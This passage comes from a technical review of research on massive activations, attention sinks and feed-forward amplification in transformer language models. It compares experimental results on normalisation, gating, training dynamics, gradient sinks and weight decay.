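where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and the two matrices pass through a narrow layer of, for example, 16 units. In the model with gated attention, adding GatedNorm reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and the loss by 0.006. Using just one gate value for the whole vector reduced the outliers about as much but brought little improvement in loss. That is good evidence for the rescaling idea, since a single factor can do nothing except make the vector smaller.

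Another variant, PreAffine, multiplies each dimension by a learned factor before RMSNorm. It reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 640, mostly by moving the outliers out of the residual stream and into the weights. The network learned large factors for a few dimensions, so extreme values still existed inside the normalisation step.

The comparison between SwiGLU and the sigmoid gate also changed when the network had other ways to rescale:

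| Model | SwiGLU: largest activation | SwiGLU: loss | Sigmoid gate: largest activation | Sigmoid gate: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 6,000 | 1.964 | 1,300 | 1.975 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 | 800 | 1.955 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 | 280 | 1.948 |

The sigmoid version starts out behind SwiGLU and ends up level or slightly ahead. Qiu and colleagues infer that SwiGLU's usual advantage comes mainly from its ability to produce outliers. They report one loss per design and don't report variation between seeds, so differences of 0.002 or 0.003 may be noise. The disappearance of the original gap is more convincing. If they are right, the feed-forward amplifier is useful because pre-norm transformers need outliers for rescaling, and it is much less useful when they don't. This is close to the weak claim, with normalisation creating part of the pressure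 to form outliers.

### Large outliers with few attention sinks

DynamicTanh gave the 7B model many sinks and small outliers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues got the opposite, few sinks and large outliers, by changing which positions counted toward the training loss. The loss normally includes every position in a text, but in some runs they included only those after the first 1,024 or 2,048, so the model learned to predict only from long contexts.

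| Positions that counted | Perplexity | Largest activation | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 5,411 | 42.1% |
| 1 to 4,096 (baseline) | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46.0% |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 38,470 | 13.0% |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 42,365 | 8.0% |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 7,193 | 1.2% |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 30,634 | 5.8% |

In one run, the largest activation grew about elevenfold while the sink ratio fell to 8%. If outliers existed only to create attention sinks, and larger outliers created stronger sinks, the ratio should not have fallen. Together with the DynamicTanh result, this shows that neither phenomenon reliably produces the other.

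The paper measures the sink ratio on texts of 64 tokens, which weakens its evidence about sinks because these models were never trained to make predictions at such early positions. Their heads might still use the first token as a sink after several thousand tokens, where training did shape their behaviour. Measuring the ratio at those later positions would settle this.

The paper doesn't explain why the outliers grew so much. One possibility is that the first token no longer has to predict anything, so its vector can become extreme and later layers don't have to return it to a normal size. The paper also doesn't explain the drop to 7,193 in one run. Without repeated runs, it is impossible to know how much these figures vary by chance.

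### When full attention moves through the network

Hybrid models let researchers change where full attention happens while keeping a feed-forward layer at every depth. Su, Sun and colleagues examined models with five kinds of linear attention, in which about one layer in twelve used full attention. They took the token that received the most attention and found where its activation peaked in each stretch of linear-attention layers. On average, at least 99.4% of these peaks came in the last layer before full attention.

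In 1.3-billion-parameter models with Gated DeltaNet, one of the five kinds, the values between spikes averaged 18% of the neighbouring peaks when every twelfth layer used full attention, and 78% when every third layer did. The researchers also found spikes before full-attention layers in 12 public models with 1.2 billion to 397 billion parameters.

When the spike moves along with a full-attention layer, a feed-forward layer could still be producing it, because every transformer layer in these models ends with one. For the same reason, the presence of feed-forward layers doesn't explain why the spike appears at one depth and not another. The most natural explanation is that full attention uses the outlier, and training causes whatever components come just before the full-attention layer to produce it.

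Gates had uneven effects here too. Adding output gates to the full-attention layer greatly reduced the spike, but a small peak remained. Removing the gates from the linear-attention layers increased the spike only moderately, even though this changed many more layers. Qiu and colleagues' results with 2B models are also evidence that full attention matters. The largest activation was 510 with linear attention in every layer and 1,800 with full attention in a quarter of the layers. Both models used SwiGLU.

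### A protected channel for the answer

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* changed the residual stream itself, to test whether outliers form because one stream has to serve as both a workspace and a record of the answer. The design splits the stream in two. Attention and feed-forward layers can write to a scratch stream $D$ and erase from it. A protected stream $C$ only accumulates, and by the end of training the model makes its predictions from $C$ alone. After each layer,

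$$C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\,P(D_\ell),$$

where $c_\ell$ is a learned gate between 0 and 1 and $P$ is a learned map. The experiment used models with 160 million and 290 million parameters, with one seed for each design.

To measure outliers, the paper averages the magnitude of each dimension over all tokens and divides the largest average by the median one. It also divides the top dimension's magnitude at the start token by its average over all tokens. The results at 290 million parameters are:

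| Stream | Largest average divided by median | Start token divided by average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard model with query-key normalisation | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Protected stream | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Protected stream, stronger sparsity penalty | 6.3 | 4.69 |
| Scratch stream | 17.8 | 2.63 |

The protected stream developed an outlier that was smaller than in the standard model but more concentrated on the start token. A stronger penalty on writing to the protected stream increased this concentration further. The 160-million-parameter model also had such an outlier, with a start-token concentration of 3.04. The paper concludes that the network needs this feature and rebuilds it in whichever stream it uses for its predictions.

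The word "rebuilds" is probably too strong. The map $P$ starts as the identity, so the protected stream begins as a weighted sum of copies of the scratch stream. The outlier was in dimension 22 in both streams, as expected from copying. The network would have had to learn to filter it out, and the training objective did not specifically reward that. Attention and feed-forward layers also still read a normalised scratch stream, so the usual reasons for outliers to form remained.

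Most of these outliers also fall far short of massive activations. In the standard model, the top dimension was no larger at the start token than elsewhere, so it looks more like an outlier dimension. In the protected stream, the two ratios imply a start-token value only about 24 times that of a typical dimension. The experiment shows that adding a separate output stream is not enough to remove outliers from small models, but it can't show whether outliers depend on the feed-forward layers, because it kept them.

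### Networks without attention

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, trained a residual MLP, which consists only of feed-forward layers with residual connections, to recognise handwritten digits. They found a few activations much larger than the rest, both in this network and in ResNet-18, a convolutional image network, where the largest reached about 15,000. Neither network has attention, so attention can't be necessary for every kind of extreme activation. Feed-forward layers aren't necessary for every kind either, since extreme activations also form in the attention-only language model.

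Residual connections seem to matter. When Fahradyan and colleagues trained an MLP without them, large activations appeared in the first layer but faded in later ones. In the residual network they analyse mathematically, each layer adds the output of a ReLU, which is never negative, so an entry can grow with depth but never shrink.

They suggest that large activations make networks more robust to small, deliberately harmful changes in the input. Each ReLU unit switches on or off at a boundary in the space of possible inputs, and a large activation can push a vector far from these boundaries, so that a small change no longer flips any units. This would be a possible cause of large values that is unrelated to attention sinks. But they acknowledge that they don't know what causes the activations to emerge during training.

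The absolute sizes are hard to compare with those in language models. The researchers removed batch normalisation from the ResNet, so its activations could grow along with its weights, and a value of 15,000 may be less exceptional there. The ResNet's values also increase gradually with depth instead of jumping at one layer.

The residual MLP's large activations appear in the same dimensions for images of the same digit and in different dimensions for different digits, so they carry information about the input. This is a more important difference from LLaMA2-7B, whose massive activations stay in two dimensions and barely change with the text. Feed-forward layers can evidently produce very large values without attention, but in these experiments they did not produce the nearly constant ones found in language models.

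## In what order do outliers, attention sinks and amplifying weights appear during pretraining?

In Pythia models, outliers and attention sinks appear at about the same time, after roughly 2 billion tokens of training. In SwiGLU models, the average alignment between gate and up rows grows much more slowly and is still rising after tens of billions of tokens. These timings come from different models, so comparing them is only a rough test of the fifth prediction, that the amplifying weights grow no later than the outliers.

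Much of the evidence comes from Pythia because its developers published 154 checkpoints of every model. The checkpoints are from step 0, the powers of two from 1 to 512, and every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. Each step processes about 2.1 million tokens, so step 512 comes after 1.1 billion tokens, step 1,000 after 2.1 billion and the last step after 300 billion.

### How outliers grow

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues followed the max-to-median ratio through training in every layer of all nine Pythia models, averaging over ten text sequences. In the middle layers, the ratio climbs quickly at first, then more and more slowly, and is still rising when training ends. In the first one to three layers and the last one or two, it peaks within the first 60,000 steps and then declines. In Pythia-1B, for example, the ratio peaks early in layers 1, 2, 3 and 16 and keeps rising in layers 4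 to 15.

They fitted both shapes with one five-parameter curve,

$$f(t)=A\,e^{-\rho x_t}\log x_t+K,\qquad x_t=\gamma t+t_0 .$$

Here $A$ sets the height, $\rho$ is the rate of decay, $\gamma$ and $t_0$ stretch and shift time, and $K$ is a baseline. The curve peaks where $x_t\log x_t=1/\rho$, so a larger $\rho$ gives an earlier peak. With $\rho=0$, the curve is a logarithm and keeps rising. The average $R^2$ over 188 layers is 0.984, so the curve accounts for about 98% of the variation over time. $R^2$ ranges from 0.931 in the smallest model to 0.996 in Pythia-1.4B.

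Such a good fit is impressive for a noisy process like training, but it is weak evidence of when outliers begin. Almost all of the run comes after the first few thousand steps, so a curve can fit the beginning badly and still have a high $R^2$. For example, a purely logarithmic curve with $t_0=1$ and $K=0$ reaches 58% of its final height by step 1,000 if $\gamma$ is 1, but only 14% if $\gamma$ is 0.001. The formula also has no distinct onset, because the logarithm starts to rise at step 0.

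### Outliers and sinks at the same checkpoints

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tracked outliers and attention sinks together in Pythia-410M and Pythia-6.9B. It measured the length of the first token's vector and the share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention on average. Both rose sharply at around step 1,000 and stayed linked for the rest of training. The variety of directions among all the tokens' vectors collapsed at the same time, but this isn't independent evidence, because the paper proves that it must happen when one vector is far longer than the rest.

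"Around step 1,000" is as precise as the public checkpoints allow, because the previous checkpoint is at step 512. Either phenomenon could have appeared several hundred steps (up to a billion tokens) before the other.

Even if outliers, attention sinks and amplifying weights appeared at the same time, the timing would not show what causes what. In trained LLaMA-3-8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted only the first feed-forward layer's output at the first token. That token's vector is normally at least a hundred times longer than the others, but after the deletion it was at most twice as long. The share of attention heads with a sink fell from 85–100% to zero. Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B build their massive activations in more than one stage. Removing one stage in these models weakened the effect, and removing all of them eliminated it.

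In these models, then, sinks depend on the outlier during the forward pass, so strong sinks could hardly form long before the outlier does. Sinks and outliers would appear together if An and colleagues are right that softmax creates a need for sinks, which makes outliers grow. They would also appear together, or nearly so, if outliers instead grow because they help to rescale the vector, and heads then make use of them.

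Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, trained two models with Pythia-410M's architecture on 15 billion tokens, one of them with a gate on its attention output. They compared 56 checkpoints, on average one for every 270 million tokens. Most of the public Pythia series has one for every 2.1 billion, so this study had a better chance of showing the order in which these features appear. The largest activation, averaged over layers, grew from 8.7 to 320 in the ungated model and never exceeded 69.4 in the gated one.

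Kim and colleagues also tracked how much attention the first token received and how much gradient reached its value vector. By the end of training, that gradient was 25 times the average for other tokens in the ungated model and about 6 times in the gated one. They build on an earlier proposal that the sink forms first and collects gradient from all the later tokens that attend to it, and that this gradient pressure then produces the massive activation. However, they report only that attention, gradients and the size of the first token's vector "co-emerge", without saying when each appeared. The gated run shows that attention affects how large the outliers become, but the order remains unresolved.

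### Dates for sinks alone

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, measures when attention sinks appear during pretraining in three models of about a billion parameters, but does not measure outliers. The models are Pythia-1B; OLMo 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI; and OLMoE, a related mixture-of-experts model. Each transformer layer in OLMoE has 64 small feed-forward networks and uses eight of them for each token.

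In Pythia-1B, none of the 128 heads had a sink at step 512, 14 (11%) had one at step 3,000, after 6.3 billion tokens, and 58% had one by the end of training. OLMo 1B had no sinks after 52 billion tokens, but 7% of its heads had one after 117 billion and 70% after 264 billion. Another passage of the paper contradicts this by putting OLMo's first sink at 10 billion tokens. OLMoE already had sinks in 3.5% of its heads at its first public checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens, so the first ones may have formed earlier.

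The Pythia date is compatible with the earlier date reported by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues. Xu sampled no checkpoints between steps 512 and 3,000, so the first sinks could have formed at any point in between, including step 1,000.

The definitions also differ, but that probably doesn't make Xu's date later. Xu counts a head as having a sink if it gives the first token more than 30 times as much attention as a typical other position. In the 256-token test sequences, that takes about 11% of the head's attention, well below the 30% required in the other study, so sinks should meet Xu's threshold earlier. But Xu assigns each head to whichever of six attention patterns is strongest, so a head with a real sink can be put in another category, for instance if its attention to the previous token is stronger. The test sequences also consist largely of random tokens, and attention patterns may be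 different on ordinary text.

Thresholds can also make growth look abrupt. A head whose attention to the first token goes from 9% to 12% changes from "no sink" to "sink". If many heads in OLMo 1B were just below the threshold at 117 billion tokens, a modest change could have contributed a lot to the jump from 7% to 70%. Definitions probably don't explain the whole gap between Pythia and OLMo, since Xu applied the same rule to both. But the models differ in their training data, feed-forward design and layer layout, and three models are too few to tell which of these differences matters.

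Sinks appear first in the middle of the network. In Pythia-1B, the 14 early sinks were in layers 7 to 9 and 11 to 15, and the first four layers never acquired any. Xu suggests that a sink can form only after the residual stream has mixed information from several tokens. A simpler possibility is that the earlier layers have no large outlier for a sink to attach to. In the same model, the steadily rising outliers that Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues found begin in layer 4. Layer 5 is the first layer that receives them as input, and all eight of its heads had sinks at the end of training. This explanation assumes that the outlier also first becomes large in layer 4, and it doesn't explain why layer 5 still had no sinks at step 3,000, when several deeper layers did.

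Xu also argues that sinks take 10 to 20 times as many tokens to form as induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it the first time. The comparison is uneven because it dates induction heads from when the first three appeared, but sinks from when half of all heads had them. In OLMoE, the first checkpoint already had a few of each. OLMo 1B is better evidence that sinks form later, since it had induction heads after 23 billion tokens and hardly any sinks before 117 billion. At least in that model, sinks don't seem to be a by-product of learning to copy.

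### When gate and up rows align

A SwiGLU hidden unit amplifies best when its gate row $p$ and up row $q$ lie along the same line. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured this alignment during 4-bit training as the absolute cosine between the two rows, averaged over each layer. The average rose steadily throughout training in both Qwen3-1.7B and a 1.3-billion-parameter model with gated linear attention.

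They explain the rise by weight decay, a standard part of training that continually shrinks all weights towards zero, and cite Fishman and colleagues' *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs* (2024) for the idea. A short calculation shows why it could work. Treat SiLU as the identity, so that the unit's value for token $t$ is $u_t=(p\cdot x_t)(q\cdot x_t)$. Let $L$ be the training loss and define the symmetric matrix

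$$M=-\sum_t \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_t}\,x_t x_t^\top .$$

The gradient then pushes $p$ in the direction $Mq$ and $q$ in the direction $Mp$, while a weight penalty of strength $c$ pulls both back. When the forces balance, $cp=Mq$ and $cq=Mp$. Adding and subtracting these equations gives

$$M(p+q)=c\,(p+q),\qquad M(p-q)=-c\,(p-q).$$

So $p+q$ must be zero or an eigenvector of $M$ with eigenvalue $c$, and $p-q$ must be zero or an eigenvector with eigenvalue $-c$. If the unit has to respond to only one direction, only one of the two can be nonzero. Then $p=q$ or $p=-q$, so the rows are perfectly aligned or exactly opposite. If the unit is useful for two responses of opposite sign, both can stay nonzero, and the rows then never align.

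This end state takes a long time to reach. AdamW, the usual optimiser, multiplies every weight by one minus the learning rate times the weight decay at each step. It also rescales the gradients, so the balance above is only approximate. Dong and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.0003 and 4 million tokens per step. At that learning rate and a weight decay of 0.1, a common choice, any part of a row that the gradient doesn't maintain shrinks by 0.003% per step. It takes about 33,000 steps, or over 130 billion tokens, to fall to 37% of its size.

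The Qwen model had higher alignment and more outliers than the linear-attention model. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference in outliers to the smaller activations that linear attention passes to the feed-forward layers. If they are right, the type of attention influences how feed-forward weights develop. However, the two models also differ in size and other respects.

### When a few hidden units come to dominate

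In *Supernodes and Halos*, Cherilyn and Safaai (2026) estimated how much the loss depends on each feed-forward hidden unit by multiplying the unit's value by the gradient that reaches it, squaring the product and averaging over tokens. Across ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, from about 1 billion to 4 trillion training tokens, the top 1% of units in each layer rose from 18.6% to 71.7% of the total.

So some concentration exists very early, since the figure would be 1% if all units were equal. Which units belong to the top group takes longer to settle. The overlap between the earliest group and the final one, measured as shared units divided by all units in either group, was 0.5%, the same as for two random groups of that size. At the last checkpoint before the end, the overlap with the final group was 46.7%, so the two groups shared about 64% of their members.

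These figures show that a feed-forward layer's most important units at 1 billion tokens need not be its most important ones later, but they don't show when the amplifier forms. The paper finds that in Llama-3.1-8B, the units that matter most to the loss overlap only weakly with those that have the largest activations, so a high-gain neuron could form early or late without changing the figures much.

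### Could late alignment have started the outliers?

The table collects the dates.

| Study | Model and feed-forward design | What it tracked | Checkpoints | First appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues | Pythia, nine sizes; GELU | Largest value divided by median | Powers of two to step 512, then every 1,000 steps | After step 0; early peaks within 60,000 steps (126 billion tokens) |
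| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Pythia-410M and 6.9B; GELU | First token's length; sinks | From the same public series | Both at about step 1,000 (2.1 billion) |
| Kim and colleagues | Pythia-410M architecture; GELU | Attention to first token; its value gradient; largest activation | 56 over 15 billion tokens | Together, with no separate dates |
| Xu | Pythia-1B; GELU | Sinks | Ten, with none between steps 512 and 3,000 | By step 3,000 (6.3 billion) |
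| Xu | OLMo 1B; SwiGLU | Sinks | Ten, roughly doubling in tokens | By step 56,000 (117 billion); elsewhere step 5,000 (10 billion) |
| Xu | OLMoE; SwiGLU experts | Sinks | Ten, starting at step 5,000 | By step 5,000 (20 billion) |
| Dong and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B and a linear-attention model; SwiGLU | Gate–up alignment; large activations | Monitored during training | Large activations by step 400 (1.6 billion); alignment rises throughout |
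| Cherilyn and Safaai | OLMo-2-7B; SwiGLU | Loss sensitivity of hidden units | Ten, from 1 billion to 4 trillion tokens | Some concentration by 1 billion; still growing at the end |

These dates suggest an argument against one version of the feed-forward hypothesis. Outliers exist after a few billion tokens, whereas strong alignment between gate and up rows takes more than a hundred billion if weight decay produces it. Alignment produced this way therefore comes too late to have started the outliers.

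The evidence for the first premise comes mostly from Pythia, whose GELU layers have no separate gate and up rows that could align. Pythia also runs attention and the feed-forward layer in parallel on the same input, so a change that attention makes to the first token doesn't reach a feed-forward layer until the following layer. In LLaMA-style models, the change reaches the feed-forward layer immediately, so the amplifier might develop on a different schedule. The Pythia results still show that outliers can form early without gate–up alignment.

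The first premise probably holds for SwiGLU models too. The 7-billion-parameter SwiGLU baseline of Sun, Canziani and colleagues had an activation of 3,818 after at most 100 billion tokens, and possibly after only 10 billion. In Li and colleagues' small SwiGLU models, the first token's largest entry was 83 times its average entry after 20 billion tokens. Both outliers were present before the 130 billion tokens that weight decay would need in the calculation above, and they may have appeared earlier than these measurements.

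Dong and colleagues come closest to testing both premises in one run. They saw large activations as early as step 400, before most of the rise in average alignment. Later in training, the largest magnitudes levelled off or fell while alignment kept increasing, the opposite of what we would expect if alignment controlled their size.

But these early spikes moved from one channel to another until at least step 5,400 and settled into fixed channels only later. Massive activations in trained models stay in the same few dimensions, so the early spikes may be a different phenomenon. Dong and colleagues also looked for the spikes in the activations around individual projections, where a large value needn't produce one in the residual stream. Growing alignment may even have helped to fix the channels in place.

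The second premise has a more serious weakness. The measured alignment is an average over thousands of hidden units, but the hypothesis requires only a few to be aligned. In a layer the size of LLaMA2-7B's, with 11,008 hidden units and 4,096 dimensions, random gate and up rows have an average absolute cosine of 0.0125. If ten units became perfectly aligned and the rest stayed random, the average would rise to 0.0134, which is too small a change to notice on a plot of a steadily rising curve. A high-gain neuron like unit 7890 could therefore have aligned in the first billion tokens, long before the average moved much.

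There is also reason to expect this, because rows can align through growth as well as through weight decay. When $M$ has one large positive eigenvalue, the gradient makes $p$ and $q$ both grow along its eigenvector, which aligns them. Suppose that each row starts as a random vector of length 1 and gains a shared component of length 3 at right angles to it. The cosine between the rows is then 9/10. This alignment takes only as long as the growth, and weight decay then slowly removes the random components. Units that training pushes hard should therefore align early, while the thousands of others align much more slowly.

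Alignment also affects the size of outliers less than the timing argument requires. For rows of fixed length, going from right angles to perfect alignment only doubles the gain, which is not enough to turn an ordinary value into one of 2,600. Most of the increase has to come from longer rows, larger down weights or a first token that points more directly at the trigger direction. The timing argument does rule out the claim that slow alignment from weight decay starts the outliers, but a feed-forward layer with long, roughly aligned rows is still a good candidate for the cause.

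### What would settle the order

None of the studies in the table measures the outlier, the first token's alignment with the trigger direction and the gain of the amplifying weights at the same checkpoints. Knowing the outlier's size alone doesn't help. In the formula $y_k\approx\lambda\,d\cos^2\theta$, either the gain $\lambda$ or the cosine could grow first. The numbers below are invented, with $d=4{,}096$:

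| Stage | If the weights grow first | If the input aligns first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $\lambda=0.1$, $\cos\theta=0.1$, output 4 | $\lambda=0.1$, $\cos\theta=0.1$, output 4 |
| Middle | $\lambda=2.5$, $\cos\theta=0.1$, output 102 | $\lambda=0.1$, $\cos\theta=0.5$, output 102 |
| End | $\lambda=2.5$, $\cos\theta=0.5$, output 2,560 | $\lambda=0.1\to2.5$, $\cos\theta=0.5$, output 2,560 |

The activation alone can't distinguish the two routes, because it goes from 4 to about 100 to 2,560 in both. On the left, the network first builds a strong amplifier, and attention then moves the first token into the trigger direction. On the right, attention first makes the first token distinct, and the feed-forward layer later learns to amplify that difference. The second route has some support, because the first token already stands out at random initialisation, though not necessarily in the trigger direction.

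Taking logarithms would separate the contributions of $\lambda$ and $\cos\theta$, since the growth of $\log y_k$ between two checkpoints is the growth of $\log\lambda$ plus twice the growth of $\log\cos\theta$. A researcher would find the amplifying layer in the finished model, identify its high-gain neurons, and then record their row lengths, down weights and gate–up angles at each earlier checkpoint, along with the first token's input. Measuring attention sinks at the same checkpoints would take little extra work.

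The public OLMo checkpoints are a natural place to start because those models use SwiGLU, but the earliest ones in these studies come after 2 billion tokens for OLMo 1B and about 1 billion for OLMo-2-7B. If outliers form as early in OLMo as in Pythia, much of the relevant period could come before these checkpoints. A new run that saved a checkpoint about every 50 steps for the first few billion tokens would be a much better test, and a model with a few hundred million parameters might be large enough.

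## What makes the amplifying weights grow?

During training, the gradient pushes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Take a single SwiGLU hidden unit with aligned gate and up rows of lengths $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and a down weight $w$, which adds $y=w\alpha\beta z^2$ to one dimension of the residual stream, where $z$ is the input's projection onto the trigger direction. Suppose the loss falls at a rate $\delta$ as $y$ rises. The pushes on the three numbers are then

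$$w:\ \alpha\beta z^2\delta,\qquad \alpha:\ w\beta z^2\delta,\qquad \beta:\ w\alpha z^2\delta .$$

With cosines of 0.5 and 0.02, $z^2$ is about 600 times larger for the first token than for an ordinary one, so a single first token can outweigh hundreds of ordinary tokens in the unit's training. Increasing any of the three numbers also makes the other two grow faster. But neither effect explains why $\delta$ should be positive, which would mean that the model benefits from a larger activation at the first token.

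### The first token collects gradients

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the benefit in the backward pass, the computation that sends gradients from the loss back through the network. If token $s$ has the attention weight $a_{ts}$ in a head's output $o_t$ for token $t$, the same weight carries that output's gradient back to the value vector $v_s$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_s}=\sum_{t\ge s}a_{ts}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_t}.$$

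The attention weights from each token sum to one, so the weights a token receives also sum to one on average. In a text of 2,048 tokens, a first token that receives half of the attention from every token has a total weight of about 1,024. If the gradients from later tokens share a component, that component is about a thousand times as large in the gradient of the first token's value vector as in the average token's.

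Chen, Lin and Yao call such a token a gradient sink. They found gradient sinks in models they had trained and in four public models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. At the normalised input of the attention layers, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. Most of the excess came through the value vectors and some through the keys. None came through the first token's query, which can't affect the output.

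The ratios may partly reflect how the researchers measured them. They summed the gradients at each position over a batch of sequences, then took the length of the sum. The first token's vector is nearly the same in every text once it has a massive activation, so its gradients probably point in more similar directions across texts, while those at other positions partly cancel. With 512 sequences, if the gradients pointed in the same direction at one position and in unrelated directions at another, the ratio would be about 23 even if the individual gradients were equally large. The measure is still reasonable for studying training, because the weights receive gradients summed over a batch.

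### How normalisation shrinks the gradient

A long vector passes back less gradient through RMSNorm. Let $h$ be a token's vector, $r$ its root-mean-square and $g_i$ the learned gains, so that the output is $y_i=g_ih_i/r$. Changing $h_j$ alters $y_j$ directly, and it alters every output through $r$. Since $\partial r/\partial h_j=h_j/(dr)$,

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial h_j}=\frac{g_i}{r}\left(\mathbf 1_{i=j}-\frac{h_ih_j}{d\,r^2}\right).$$

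Write $u_i=g_i\,\partial L/\partial y_i$ for the gradient at the output, with the gains included. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_h L=\frac1r\left(u-\frac{h\cdot u}{h\cdot h}\,h\right),\qquad \|\nabla_h L\|\le\frac{\|u\|}{r}.$$

The bracket removes the part of $u$ that lies along $h$, which can only shorten $u$, and the result is divided by $r$. A first token with entries of 2,600 and 1,500 has an $r$ of about 47, whereas a vector with entries of 0.2 has an $r$ of 0.2, so dividing by $r$ makes the same output gradient about 235 times weaker for the first token.

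Chen, Lin and Yao observed this compression in their models. The first token's gradient grew enormously as it passed back through an attention layer, and RMSNorm then shrank it, most strongly where the vector was longest. The gradient in the residual stream therefore had about the same length on both sides of the layer. They propose that massive activations form during training to regulate these large gradients.

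The formula explains why a large vector is useful in this way, but not how training makes it large. Gradient descent minimizes the loss, not the size of the gradients. The gradient through RMSNorm also has no component along $h$, so it does not directly lengthen the vector. It could do so indirectly, because a step at right angles to a vector makes it longer. For example, a vector of length 10 that moves sideways by 3 ends up with a length of 10.4. Large gradients would cause large sideways steps until the vector was long enough to weaken the gradients. This is a plausible explanation for the growth, but the experiments do not test it.

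### Weakening the gradient without removing the sinks

If gradient pressure causes massive activations, relieving it should shrink them even when attention sinks remain. Chen, Lin and Yao tested this with V-scale, which multiplies each value vector by a factor that depends on its own length:

$$\hat v=\frac{\|v\|^2}{\|v\|^2+C}\,v .$$

Sink tokens usually have short value vectors, so V-scale affects them most. When $\|v\|^2$ is a tenth of $C$, V-scale multiplies the gradient perpendicular to $v$ by 0.09 and the gradient along $v$ by 0.26. When $\|v\|^2$ is ten times $C$, the multipliers are 0.91 and 1.07. Each head learns its own $C$. The attention weights depend only on queries and keys, so the heads can still form sinks.

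The researchers trained matched models with about 100 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters, on 10 to 26 billion tokens. In the 300-million-parameter model, V-scale reduced the median gradient ratio from 40.3 to 5.6. Attention sinks were as common as without V-scale, and slightly more common in several layers, but the first token's vector in the residual stream was clearly shorter. At 1 billion parameters, perplexity was 22.83 with V-scale and 22.84 without it, so the larger activations weren't necessary for predicting text well.

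V-scale also shrinks the value vectors on the forward pass, which could be why massive activations are smaller. To test this, the researchers trained another 300-million-parameter model, leaving the forward pass unchanged and applying V-scale's scaling only to the gradients. Massive activations shrank by a similar amount, and substantial sinks remained.

This control separates a large activation's effect on the forward pass from its effect on gradients, which normally occur together. Qiu and colleagues argue that outliers are useful on the forward pass because normalisation lets them scale down the rest of a token's vector. The control left that use intact, and the activations still shrank, so forward rescaling can't be the only reason they grow. Qiu and colleagues' own experiments can't separate the two effects. For example, their PreAffine change reduced the peak activation of a 24.6-billion-parameter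 mixture-of-experts model from 1,960 to 988, but its learned factors affect gradients as well as values.

The control's altered gradients are no longer the true gradients of the loss, and they carry less of whatever signal trained the network to change the first token's vector. Massive activations may therefore have shrunk because the amplifying weights lost part of their training signal. They may instead have shrunk because there was less pressure for them to relieve, and only this explanation makes them regulators.

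On either reading, a change to attention's gradients apparently makes the network learn a weaker feed-forward amplifier. The largest reduction was in the outputs of the feed-forward layers, which V-scale doesn't change directly. The hidden values inside those layers seem to have become less extreme too. When the researchers stored only the inputs and weights of the down projections in 8 bits, using one fixed scale for each layer's inputs, the ordinary 1-billion-parameter model lost almost all its ability to retrieve a fact from a 2,048-token text, while the V-scale model kept much of that ability.

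### What stops the growth?

The normalisation bound sets a minimum size for the vector but no maximum. McClendon and colleagues investigated what limits the growth, mainly in a model with 51 million parameters, 512 dimensions and about 2 billion training tokens. From a checkpoint near the peak, they continued training for 8,000 steps with and without weight decay, using the same batches and stored optimiser state. The median activation at the sink token kept rising without weight decay. With weight decay, it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate declined as usual.

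The massive activation itself was noisier, and at a constant learning rate it levelled off instead of falling. The controlled comparison therefore shows that weight decay limits the general scale of activations, but not that it limits the massive activation.

A second experiment did follow the outlier, using weight-decay coefficients from 0.05 to 0.4. Stronger decay made the outlier peak earlier and lower. Its peak height was roughly proportional to $\kappa^{-1/2}$, where $\kappa$ is the coefficient (the paper's $\lambda$). With no decay, the outlier did not peak during the observed training.

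McClendon and colleagues explain the peak as a balance. Let $w$ now stand for all the weights that write to the massive dimension, in both attention and feed-forward layers. At each step, the AdamW optimiser changes them by

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta(\Delta+\kappa w),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\Delta$ is the gradient after AdamW has rescaled it. The relative push along the existing weights is $f=-(w\cdot\Delta)/\|w\|^2$. If $f$ exceeds $\kappa$, the weights grow, and they stop growing when the two are equal. The table uses invented numbers in which the push is 4,000 divided by the square of the activation.

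| Activation | Push $f$ | Push minus decay, $\kappa=0.1$ | Push minus decay, $\kappa=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 400 | 0.025 | −0.075 | −0.375 |

Growth stops at an activation of 200 with the weaker decay and 100 with the stronger one. Quadrupling the decay halves the peak, consistent with the $\kappa^{-1/2}$ scaling. The approach to the peak is slow because the growth rate is multiplied by the learning rate $\eta$. At an activation of 100, with a decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0006, the weights grow by 0.018% per step.

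The inverse-square push is an inference from the measured peaks, so the peaks can't also serve as independent evidence for it. The derivation also drops a small term, the squared length of each step, that could produce the same exponent. If the updates were all at right angles to $w$ and had length $S$ before multiplication by the learning rate, decay would balance the sideways growth at

$$\|w\|=S\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\kappa}},$$

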